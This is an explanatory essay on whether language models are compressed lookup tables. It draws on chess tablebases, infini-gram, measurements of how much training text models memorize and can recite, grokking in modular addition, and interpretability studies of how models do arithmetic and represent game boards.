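Chess programs use real lookup tables for the end of the game. The Syzygy tablebases give the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces, except those that still allow castling. The seven-piece set dates from 2018 and covers about 424 trillion positions. The software that builds such a table starts from checkmates and works backwards. A position is won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one won for the opponent.

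The tablebases are also compressed, to around 18 terabytes, or a third of a bit per position. They are literally compressed lookup tables, and they show what to expect of one. Within their range they play perfectly, including some wins that take hundreds of moves and that no grandmaster could find. The seven-piece tables have no entry for a position with eight pieces. If the rules changed so that stalemate counted as a win, many entries would be wrong, and the software would have to rebuild the tables. Cunningham's example of "chmess" is meant to detect this pattern, and the tablebases show its most extreme form.

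*Infini-gram* (Jiacheng Liu, Sewon Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a lookup table for text, built over a collection of five trillion tokens. To predict the next token, the table finds the longest stretch of text at the end of the prompt that also occurs in the collection, and checks which token followed it each time. The search is fast because it uses a sorted index of every position in the collection, and each comparison halves the part of the index left to search. Finding a phrase among five trillion positions takes about 42 comparisons.

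On human-written text that was not in its collection, infini-gram correctly predicted the next token 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a table limited to five-token phrases. When infini-gram could match at least 16 tokens, it was right more than 75% of the time. So nearly half of next-token prediction requires no grammar, arithmetic or understanding of the text, and a language model's success on those tokens is little evidence that it uses any of these. Combining infini-gram with neural language models also improved the models' predictions, even for large models, so the table supplied information that the models had not retained.

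Infini-gram does badly when the right continuation depends on something earlier in the prompt that the match leaves out. Suppose a prompt reads "The crate weighs 4,318 grams. Twice that is". The longest match in the collection might be only "Twice that is", and the words that follow it there would come from unrelated documents. Liu, Min and colleagues found that when a model used infini-gram's predictions to write at length, it could pick a completely irrelevant token and go off topic. Current models can hold a long conversation about a new problem, which a system that only matched fragments could not do.

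### What people mean by "compressed lookup table"

In the weakest sense, every system with a finite number of possible inputs is equivalent to some lookup table. This is true of pocket calculators and language models. Block argued that it is also true of people over a limited time, since we could round off their sensory input finely enough not to change what they do. Knowing that a language model is equivalent to a table doesn't help us understand how it works or predict what it will get wrong.

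A stronger claim is that a model stores examples and answers a new question by finding the most similar ones, as the game-playing program Chollet imagined does. Millière and Buckner describe a sophisticated sceptic who holds that models interpolate between memorized examples, so they do well on tasks their training data covers densely and become unreliable elsewhere.

Pedro Domingos (2020) seemed to prove something like this in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A kernel machine keeps its training examples, measures how similar a new input is to each, and adds up their weighted votes. Gradient descent is the usual procedure for nudging a network's parameters $w$ to lower the loss. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for a new input $x$, and let $L_i'$ be the rate at which the loss on training example $x_i$ changes with the model's output for it. If the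 nudges are very small, the output for $x$ changes during training at the rate

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_i L_i'\;\nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x_i)$$

The product at the end is large when the same parameter change would move the outputs for $x$ and $x_i$ in the same direction, so it measures similarity. Adding up the changes in the output over all of training gives the final output as the starting output plus a contribution from every training example.

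The mathematics is correct, but it applies equally to models that learn an exact rule. Take a model with one parameter, $f(x)=wx$, which starts at $w=0$ and trains on two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. Training brings $w$ to 2, so the model correctly outputs 2,000,000 for an input of 1,000,000, which is very far from its training data. Domingos's formula describes this output as a weighted vote of the two examples. But the formula measures similarity as $x$ times $x_i$, which makes 1,000,000 far more "similar" to 2 than 2 is to itself. The trained model contains only one number, so it can't be looking up two stored examples. The formula describes how each example influenced the output through training, but it doesn't show whether the model matches cases or follows a rule.

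Another version of the charge is that a model stores fragments of text and splices them together. Infini-gram works like this, as did the phrase tables in the translation systems that Halevy and colleagues praised. Such systems often produce sentences nobody has written before, so that alone doesn't refute the charge. Long passages that stay consistent with unusual facts in the prompt are better evidence against it.

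Finally, a model might be a patchwork of narrow rules. Block mentions a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords. If a sentence contained "father", the program might ask what else came to mind when the user thought of their father. Such a rule isn't a table entry, because it covers an unlimited number of sentences. But a collection of these rules shares a table's main weakness, which is that it gives no useful answer in cases the rules don't cover. Chollet's description of a network as millions of small programs, which the prompt retrieves, fits this version of the lookup table claim. This version is the hardest to dismiss, because a patchwork could be small enough to fit in a model and still handle a vast number of prompts. Evidence about it has to come from examining the insides of trained networks and testing them on unfamiliar problems.

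### The argument from data hunger

The usual argument that language models are lookup tables starts from how much data they need. Set out in steps, it goes:

1. Language models need far more examples than people do.
2. A learner that needs so many examples is storing cases and not finding rules.
3. A learner that stores cases loses its skill away from its data, and language models do lose theirs.
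4. So a language model is a lookup table.

The first premise is true of pretraining and of teaching a model a lasting skill, though the best models now learn some unfamiliar games from less experience than people need.

The second premise is false as a general rule. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time. After 10,000 tosses, the typical error in the measured share of heads is half a percentage point, so a learner needs about that many tosses to tell the coin from a fair one with reasonable confidence. It needs that much data because the tosses are noisy, yet it learns only a single number. Having many possible rules to choose from also increases the data needed, as with the learner that needed about 70,000 examples to choose among $2^{1000}$ candidates. Language is noisy and allows a huge number of possible rules, so we should expect anyone who starts with few assumptions about it to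 need a lot of text, whatever they end up learning. Researchers have also seen small networks memorize their training examples first and find a general rule much later, a phenomenon called grokking.

In fact, each combination of data needs and method is possible:

| | Few examples | Many examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stores cases | A chess tablebase, which software computes from the rules without any games | Infini-gram, with trillions of tokens |
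| Finds a rule | A straight line through two exact points | The share of heads for a slightly biased coin |

Needing a lot of data could still be weak evidence that a model is a lookup table. A table filled only from examples needs at least one example for every input it can answer, so a learner that needs fewer cannot be such a table. But almost any other kind of learner might also need many examples.

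The third premise combines a claim about tables with a claim about models. Tables fail on inputs they don't contain, but rules with a limited scope also fail outside that scope. The network that predicted orbits by fitting ellipses had learned a real rule, and it would presumably still have gone wrong if a second star had entered the system. People who can multiply two-digit numbers in their heads usually fail with six-digit ones, because they lose track of the intermediate results. So we need to know how a model fails on unfamiliar problems before we can infer what it was doing. How often current models fail on such problems is a question for experiments.

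### Scaling curves cannot settle the question

Marcus Hutter showed in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) that a pure memorizer's loss can fall smoothly as it gets more data, just as a language model's does. A smooth curve is therefore not enough to show that a model is gradually discovering the rules of language.

His memorizer receives a stream of items, each with a fixed label. It stores every item with its label and correctly labels only items it has already stored. The items have a long tail, meaning a few are common and a great many are rare. The probability of the $i$-th most common item is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where a smaller $\alpha$ gives a heavier tail.

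After $n$ examples, the memorizer has probably seen the items whose probability is above about $1/n$. Ignoring constants, these are the items up to number $n^{1/(1+\alpha)}$. Its error rate is the total probability of the rest. The items beyond number $m$ have a total probability of about $m^{-\alpha}$, so

$$\text{error}\approx\left(n^{1/(1+\alpha)}\right)^{-\alpha}=n^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$$

This is a power law, even though the memorizer never generalizes. When $\alpha=1$, the exponent is one half, and the memorizer gets about 7% of items wrong after 100 examples and 0.7% after 10,000. The corrected Chinchilla law has an exponent of 0.37 for data, which a memorizer would match with $\alpha$ at about 0.58. The two measures differ, since one is an error rate and the other is the part of the loss due to limited training, but the shape of the curve doesn't rule out memorization.

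A power law is not evidence of memorization either. The typical error in estimating the coin's share of heads from $n$ flips is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is also a power law with an exponent of one half. The memorizer with $\alpha=1$ and the learner estimating a single number both need a hundred times more data to make their errors ten times smaller.

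## How much training data a model stores and how it compresses the rest

Researchers can estimate, in bits, how much of its training text a model has stored, which the shape of a learning curve doesn't reveal. They rely on the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same task.

### Prediction as compression

Suppose two people have copies of the same language model, and one wants to send the other a text in as few bits as possible. A token takes one bit to send if the model gives it a probability of one half, two bits if the probability is one quarter, and in general $-\log_2 p$ bits if the probability is $p$. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that the number of bits for a whole text is approximately the sum over its tokens. This sum is the model's total loss on the text, converted to bits, so anything that lowers the loss also makes the compressed file smaller.

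Arithmetic coding achieves this. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the part that belongs to the actual token. The sender then divides that part in the same way for the next token, and so on. A text with total probability $P$ gets an interval of width $P$, and specifying a number inside it takes about $-\log_2 P$ binary digits. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions, and uses the number to recover the tokens.

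Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used the language model Chinchilla to compress data. It shrank a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.3% of their original size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. Although Chinchilla had trained mainly on text, it also compressed fragments of photographs to less than half their size and recorded speech to about a fifth, beating formats designed for images and audio. A table of stored text would have no entries for these photographs, so Chinchilla had to find patterns in the first part of each 2,048-byte sample and use them to predict the rest.

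These figures exclude the size of the model. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than the one gigabyte of Wikipedia being compressed. A model this large saves space only when it compresses an enormous amount of text, such as its own training set. At the loss of 1.974 that the corrected scaling law predicts, each of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens takes 2.85 bits to encode, so the whole set takes about 500 gigabytes. Adding the parameters makes 640 gigabytes, compared with roughly 5,600 gigabytes for the uncompressed text. But developers keep only the parameters, and nobody could recover the whole training text without the other 500 gigabytes.

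Delétang and colleagues mention another way to measure compressed size, in which the sender and receiver both start with the same untrained network and train it on each passage once they have both seen it. The sender never has to transmit the parameters, and the compressed length of each passage is set by the network's loss on it before training on it. A network that learns from fewer examples produces a shorter file, so by this measure sample efficiency and good compression are nearly the same thing.

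### Separating memorization from generalization

If a model correctly answers "What is 2 to the power of 100?", it may have stored the 31-digit answer or it may have calculated it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore don't treat reproducing a training text as proof of memorization. They use a second model as a reference for what general regularities can predict, and count only the bits that the trained model saves beyond that:

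$$\text{mem}(x)=\log_2\frac{\max\{P_{\text{model}}(x),\,P_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{P_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

If the reference needs 200 bits to encode a paragraph and the trained model needs 50, the trained model has memorized 150 bits of the paragraph. It has memorized none of it if the reference also needs only 50.

The accuracy of the result depends on the reference. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used a reference model trained on a much larger collection that included the same passages. If both models had stored a passage, this method would count it as general knowledge.

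Random strings avoid the problem because they have no regularities to learn, so every bit that a model saves must come from memorization. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn independently from 2,048 equally likely ones, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. The researchers trained small models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on larger and larger sets of strings. The models memorized small sets completely, but with larger sets the total memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

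Training may not find the best way to store the strings, so the true capacity could be higher. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower figure for small sets of extra parameters attached to an existing model. The best result, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, was 2.00 bits per extra parameter, which is also a lower bound on capacity.

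### The capacity of a 70-billion-parameter model

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters can memorize 252 billion bits, or about 31.5 gigabytes. A typical training set for such a model is 15 trillion tokens, which Morris and colleagues put at about 7 terabytes. Even if the model used all of its capacity to store text, leaving none for grammar or arithmetic, it could hold less than 0.5% of that training set.

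This estimate applies a measurement from small models to one 3,500 times larger than the largest of them. Morris and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but only to test a formula for how easily someone can tell whether a passage was in the training data. Even so, the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, because a 16-bit parameter can't hold more than 16 bits. The model therefore can't store more than 140 gigabytes, and the training text is still 50 times larger.

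Half of one percent of the training data can still be a lot of text. *The Great Gatsby* has about 270,000 characters, which take up 34 kilobytes at one bit per character. A capacity of 31.5 gigabytes is enough for about 900,000 books of that length.

Morris and colleagues also trained their small models on web text with duplicates removed. As they added text, memorization rose until the model was roughly full and then fell, and predictions on new text began to improve at about the same point. They suggest that a model without room to store each passage has to share information between passages, which leads it to learn general patterns. With enough text, the models completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen. They still memorized some passages, mostly ones with rare words. One model trained mainly on English could recite a whole Japanese passage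 from its first token.

### Books that models can recite

Outside such experiments, training sets contain many copies of popular texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, repeating this every ten characters. They counted a passage as memorized if this probability was at least one in a thousand, a demanding standard because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token. In books published after the models were trained, no passage reached even one in a quadrillion, except for copyright notices and popular quotations.

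Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorized these shares of five of the books:

| Book | Share memorized |
|---|---|
| *1984* | effectively all |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.1% |
| *Beloved* | 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* | under 0.4% |

The researchers deliberately included popular books, so these books are not a random sample. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the full collection of nearly 200,000 books that these came from. Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books.

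Llama 3.1 70B could also recite a book, which is harder than reciting isolated passages. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", the model generated almost all of *Harry Potter*, continuing each time from its own earlier output. The researchers had to insert the chapter headings because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

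Repetition explains part of the variation between books. The passages of *Beloved* that all seven of the largest models had memorized contain famous quotations that appear all over the internet. Larger models generally memorize more. But DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model had memorized only 3.9% of *The Alchemist*, and Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 only 5.8%, so developers' choices about data and training must matter too. Nobody fully understands why models memorize some texts and not others.

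These percentages underestimate what the models have stored. The share of *Beloved* that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce rose from 12.5% to nearly 80% when the context grew from 50 tokens to 800. A test for exact matches also misses passages that a model reproduces with small errors. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model would never reproduce exactly but would reproduce with at most five small edits 86% of the time.

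### The blurry JPEG

Before these measurements, the best-known description of a language model as a compressed copy came from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. His *New Yorker* essay, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), begins with a photocopier that saved space by storing similar-looking parts of a page only once. When a construction company copied a floor plan, three rooms of different sizes all came out labelled 14.13 square metres. Chiang argued that a chatbot's false statements are the same kind of error, plausible guesses that replace information lost in compression. He also thought that ChatGPT seemed to understand its material because it paraphrased, when it paraphrased only because it hadn't kept the exact words.

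The calculation for a 70-billion-parameter model supports part of Chiang's claim, since a model that small has to discard nearly all the detail in its training text. Chiang also wrote that anyone looking for an exact sequence of words in the model will never find it, but *1984* is a clear counterexample. In *The Fallacy of Compression*, the legal scholar Sag objects that a JPEG discards the same kinds of detail from every picture, whereas a language model may keep one book word for word and almost nothing of the next. Calling both compression therefore doesn't tell us what a particular model has kept.

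In *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, the AI researcher Cho accepts the analogy but draws a different conclusion. Both kinds of compression give some probability to things that were not in the original. This is a defect in a photograph, but it allows a language model to produce new sentences, so the interesting question is why so many of those sentences are good.

Chiang's own example of a file with a million arithmetic problems is the best reply to his analogy. The best way to compress the file is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which would also solve problems that are not in the file. More generally, when data follow a law, their shortest description is the law plus any details it doesn't determine. Solomonoff induction favours short programs for a similar reason.

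Chiang thought GPT-3 had not learned the rule for addition. It could add two-digit numbers, but it was right only 10% of the time with five-digit numbers and didn't seem to carry digits. This was good evidence about GPT-3, but it didn't show that a model trained to predict text can never learn a rule.

Saving a JPEG repeatedly makes it worse, so Chiang also wrote that the analogy would stop applying once models produced text as good as the text they had trained on. Developers now routinely train new models on text that older models wrote. By Chiang's test, the analogy no longer holds, at least where developers can filter the text or check the answers. However, filtering and checking add information, which resaving a JPEG does not do.

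### A network that learns to add

The clearest example of a network replacing stored answers with a rule is a small one that learned addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, where 0 follows 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. A table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes, while the rule "add, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more" takes a few dozen bytes.

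In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums, about 3,830, and tested it on the others. It soon got every training sum right but still did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%, a case of grokking.

The researchers then worked out the method from the network's parameters. The network converts each number $a$ into an angle, $2\pi ka/113$, and represents it by its sine and cosine. It combines the angles for $a$ and $b$ using the standard identities, such as

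$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

and gives each possible answer $c$ a score close to

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),\qquad k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are weights. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is the correct answer. Going once around the circle is the same as subtracting 113, so the method doesn't need a separate step for large totals.

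The network needs several values of $k$ because one wave barely separates the correct answer, which scores 1, from the highest-scoring wrong answer, at 0.998. With all five waves weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.6.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed everything from the network's output except these five waves. The loss fell by 70%, so the rest had only been adding noise. Removing any one of the five made the network much worse.

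They also used the waves to track the network's shift from memorizing to the trigonometric method during training. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorized answers without using the waves. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the trigonometric method took over on the training sums, but accuracy on new sums stayed low because the memorized answers still interfered. By epoch 14,000, weight decay had removed most of the memorized answers. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, the network never generalized.

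Weight decay favours the rule because each memorized answer needs some parameters to stay large, while the rule needs no larger parameters to cover many sums than to cover a few. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of networks, describes this as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a more efficient generalizing one. A table of only a few answers needs smaller parameters than the rule does, so the theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing if it trains further on too few examples.

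The network also had enough capacity to store the answers to its training sums about 30 times over, assuming 3.6 bits for each of its roughly 225,000 parameters. So running out of capacity, which Morris and colleagues suggest is why models generalize on text, can't be the only reason that networks generalize.

### How model size affects the outcome

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studied how a network's size affects this competition. They trained small transformers of many sizes on half of each table, mostly for modular division. The smallest networks learned neither the training answers nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones generalized immediately, without memorizing first, and still larger ones memorized first and generalized later.

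Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorizing and generalizing. They measured how long each network took to memorize an equally large table of random answers and how long it took to generalize on the real one. Larger networks did both faster, but memorization sped up more, so beyond a certain size a network memorizes the training answers before it finds the rule. The size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which grokking began, although it was typically about 48% larger.

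Some networks generalized immediately even though they had enough capacity to memorize, which is further evidence that lack of capacity isn't what forces a network to find a rule. The smallest successful networks had slightly too little capacity to store the training answers in a table. For division modulo 113, the training half has 6,328 answers, or about 43,000 bits. Networks of this design stored only 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorizing that half should take about 55,000 parameters. Some slightly smaller networks learned both halves almost perfectly.

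These results may not carry over to large language models. Arithmetic has one exact rule, and the networks saw the same examples hundreds or thousands of times. A language model sees most of its text only a few times and has to learn many regularities of different strengths.

### When a compressed table stops being a table

A compressed table is still a table. The Syzygy chess tables are heavily compressed, but unpacking them recovers exactly the entries that the software put in. Merging similar entries, as the photocopier did, makes a table smaller and less accurate but doesn't turn it into a rule, so it is still no use far from its entries.

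A compressed table is no longer a table once it reliably gives correct answers that nobody entered and that can't be copied from similar entries. Nanda's network reliably answers the roughly 8,940 sums left out of its training data, and it can't do this by copying from neighbouring sums, since the answer to 41 + 30, for example, is wrong for 40 + 30. The network also doesn't meet the stricter definition of a lookup table, in which changing one entry changes only one answer, because damaging one of its five waves affects answers throughout the table.

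The network changed gradually from behaving like a lookup table at epoch 1,400 to following a rule by epoch 14,000, and in between it contained both the table and the rule. Even the finished network can add only modulo 113, because it has no representation of any number above 112.

A large language model can also be partly a lookup table. Llama 3.1 70B works like one when it recites *1984*, but such a model has room for so little of its training data that stored text can account for only a small part of what it does. The rest may consist of general methods or of many narrow rules.

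## Retrieval, rules of thumb and algorithms inside trained networks

Researchers can look for stored answers, narrow rules and general methods directly by tracing what a network does as it produces a token. They record the activity of its units, form a hypothesis about what some of them do, then change that activity and see whether the output changes as predicted. They need to test the effect of changing the activity because a network can contain information it never uses.

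### Stores of keys and values

A transformer alternates attention with feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately and hold about two-thirds of the parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described each feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. If $x$ is the network's representation of the text so far, the layer's output is, apart from a constant,

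$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Each key $k_i$ is a row of parameters that responds to certain patterns in the text, and $f$ turns negative responses into zeros. The more strongly a key responds, the more of its value $v_i$ the layer adds to the representation, which makes some next tokens more probable and others less.

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They picked 160 keys at random, found the 25 training passages that each key responded to most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and an average of 3.6 per key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

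Hundreds of keys in each layer responded to a typical input, whereas in a strict lookup table a single entry determines each answer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked next token was not the top-ranked token of any single value. When a value's top-ranked token did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time. Single entries may therefore handle some very common patterns, but most outputs are blends of several values.

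Individual facts behave more like table entries. Meng and colleagues (2022) found that they could change one fact in a model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, by editing the parameters of a single feed-forward layer. The model then gave the new answer to differently worded prompts too, so the entry was not tied to one sentence.

A model can also combine stored facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model's neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained 30 million artificial units, called features, to imitate its feed-forward layers. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognizable meaning.

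When Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Texas were active as an intermediate step. Researchers suppressed these features and activated the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only stored the whole sentence, there would have been no Texas step to replace. But the researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin working alongside the two-step route.

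### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

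The last digit narrows the answer to 85, 95, 105 and so on, and the estimate of 92 picks out 95. Since these candidates are ten apart, the estimate only has to be within five of the true sum. The model can therefore skip the step children learn, carrying a one from the units to the tens, and still get the right answer.

The researchers call the "6 plus 9" feature a lookup table feature because it links a stored pair of digits to a stored result. The feature was also active in prompts that don't look like sums. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation had started at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature helped the model predict the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9",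 the prediction changed to 1998.

Haiku's digit sums seem to work like the small table in Levesque's pamphlet. The model has memorized them, but it uses them as part of a procedure that can solve many problems it hasn't memorized.

Asking the model how it got the answer doesn't reveal any of this. Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but its ability to add came separately, from training that adjusted its parameters until the answers were right.

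### Rules of thumb or trigonometry

Two other teams studied addition in open models and described it in ways that sound incompatible. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents their accounts as opposing views, one that the models use heuristics (rules of thumb) and the other that they use an algorithm.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined single neurons, each of which is one key with its value, in four models with between 6 billion and 70 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough for most of the model's accuracy on a given operation. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range more probable. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each make 158 slightly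 more probable, until it is the most probable answer.

They tested this by switching off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The model could still solve many of the affected problems because other rules also supported the right answer. With no neurons switched off, more rules applied, on average, to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but they gave the correct answer less total support.

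Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized sums. In Pythia-6.9B, these heuristics already explained most of the accuracy of the earliest saved version that could do arithmetic well. The researchers found no sign that the model had first used a different method, whereas the small network memorized its sums before it learned modular addition.

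Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, first examined how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also used, and the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Nine quantities described the representation of a number $a$ from 0 to 99 quite well: $a$ itself, and $\cos(2\pi a/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi a/T)$ for $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each $T$ places the numbers around a circle. Numbers with the same last digit share a point on the circle for $T$ = 10, and even numbers are opposite odd ones on the circle for $T$ = 2.

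Adding then works like turning the hand of a clock. On the circle for 10, 36 is six-tenths of a turn from the start. Adding 59 moves the hand another nine-tenths, ignoring whole turns, so it ends halfway round, at 5. In GPT-J, attention in layers 9 to 14 brings the two numbers together, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 construct the sum, and later layers turn it into a token.

To check that the model uses these circles, the researchers gave GPT-J a problem with a wrong first number, then inserted their nine-part description of the right one. This had 86% of the effect of inserting the model's real representation. When the task was multiplying by 1.5, the figure was only 66%, so the model probably uses something else as well. The researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, although they suspect it relies on the standard trigonometric identities.

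These findings conflict less than the two conclusions suggest. Consider a neuron whose input is

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(a+b-5)}{10}\right)$$

This is 1 when the sum of $a$ and $b$ ends in 5, and at most 0.81 otherwise. If the neuron responds only above 0.9, its response is both a rule of thumb for sums that end in 5 and a reading from a clock. Both descriptions fit because the trigonometry describes what the neurons receive, while the heuristics describe how they respond to it. Similarly, Haiku's last-digit path serves the same purpose as the small circles, and its estimate serves the same purpose as the largest circle and the plain value of $a$.

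The remaining disagreement is whether this counts as an algorithm. An exact clock would never make a mistake, but GPT-J got only 80.5% of two-number sums right and Llama 3.1 8B got 98%. Both teams used only numbers that fit into a single token, so neither showed that the method extends to longer ones. But the rules work together too systematically to be an arbitrary collection.

Later work favours a shared procedure, at least in one model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same addition mechanism for ordinary numbers and for things that repeat in cycles of 7, 12 or 24. To find the month six months after August, for example, it would calculate 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. The researchers traced part of the mechanism to just 28 neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that neurons in other Llama models mostly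 follow the same rules whether a problem appears in symbols, words or code, though agreement is lower for division.

Circles in a model's representation of numbers do not prove that the model uses them to calculate. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that the wave patterns appear in every kind of language model it examined, but make numbers easy to separate only with certain training data, network designs and training procedures. A model may also have more than one method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) favours a heuristic explanation of how models compare measurements, but does not rule out that the same model might also do exact calculations.

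### Networks that play board games

Board games make it easier to test whether a network represents the situation behind its data, because researchers know the true state of the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, written as lists of moves. The network never received a picture of the board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves with almost no errors. The researchers trained another version on data that excluded every game beginning with one of the four possible opening moves. This version still predicted legal moves in the excluded games almost perfectly, which a table of memorized games could not do.

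They then trained a second network to predict each square's contents from the first network's internal activity. The second network was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the first network was untrained. When they changed the activity to flip a disc on this internal board, the first network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position, even if no legal game could reach it. Unlike the network that predicted orbits, which failed to represent the forces behind its data, this one represented the state that the rules of its game depend on.

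The Othello network represents the board internally, but it may not apply the rules as a person would. Nikankin and colleagues cite later work that found the network relies on many separate heuristics. They point out that heuristics can be enough for a board game, but that no heuristic is likely to cover all of arithmetic. An Othello board has only 64 squares, so a large enough set of local rules could cover every case.

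Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without the search through possible moves that normally accompanies it. They used positions where the network rated a single line of play as best. They could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activity on the square where that later move would land also did unusual damage to the network's choice of first move. So the network looks ahead in at least some positions, even without a search program.

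Ruoss and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate the judgements of the chess engine Stockfish. Stockfish had searched ahead from positions in 10 million games and produced about 15 billion evaluations of possible moves. The trained network rates each legal move once and plays the one it rates highest, without searching ahead. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

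This network was trained on something close to a table, but it couldn't have stored the table, because at 3.6 bits per parameter it has room for less than a tenth of a bit per evaluation. It must have found regularities that let it evaluate new positions, whereas the chess tablebases can't evaluate positions with more than seven pieces. When several moves all appear certain to win, the network may switch between them instead of finishing the game, because it evaluates each position afresh without following a plan. The researchers didn't trace its calculations, so nobody can tell from its rating whether it looks ahead like Leela's network or just recognizes good positions.

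### Removing the parameters used for memorized text

Another way to distinguish recall from reasoning is to damage a model's memory and see which other abilities suffer. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) did this with OLMo-2 7B, an open model that could recite passages from its training text.

They measured curvature to find the parameters to remove. If moving the parameters a small distance $s$ in some direction raises the loss on a passage by about $\tfrac{1}{2}hs^2$, then $h$ is the curvature in that direction. For a passage that the model has memorized, a small change in the right direction can stop the model from reciting it, so $h$ is large in that direction. Other passages don't depend on that direction. Suppose $h$ is 100 for one memorized passage and zero for 999 others. The average across all 1,000 is then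 0.1. A direction that all 1,000 passages use, each with $h=1$, has an average of 1. Removing directions with low average curvature should therefore remove memorized passages and keep whatever many passages rely on.

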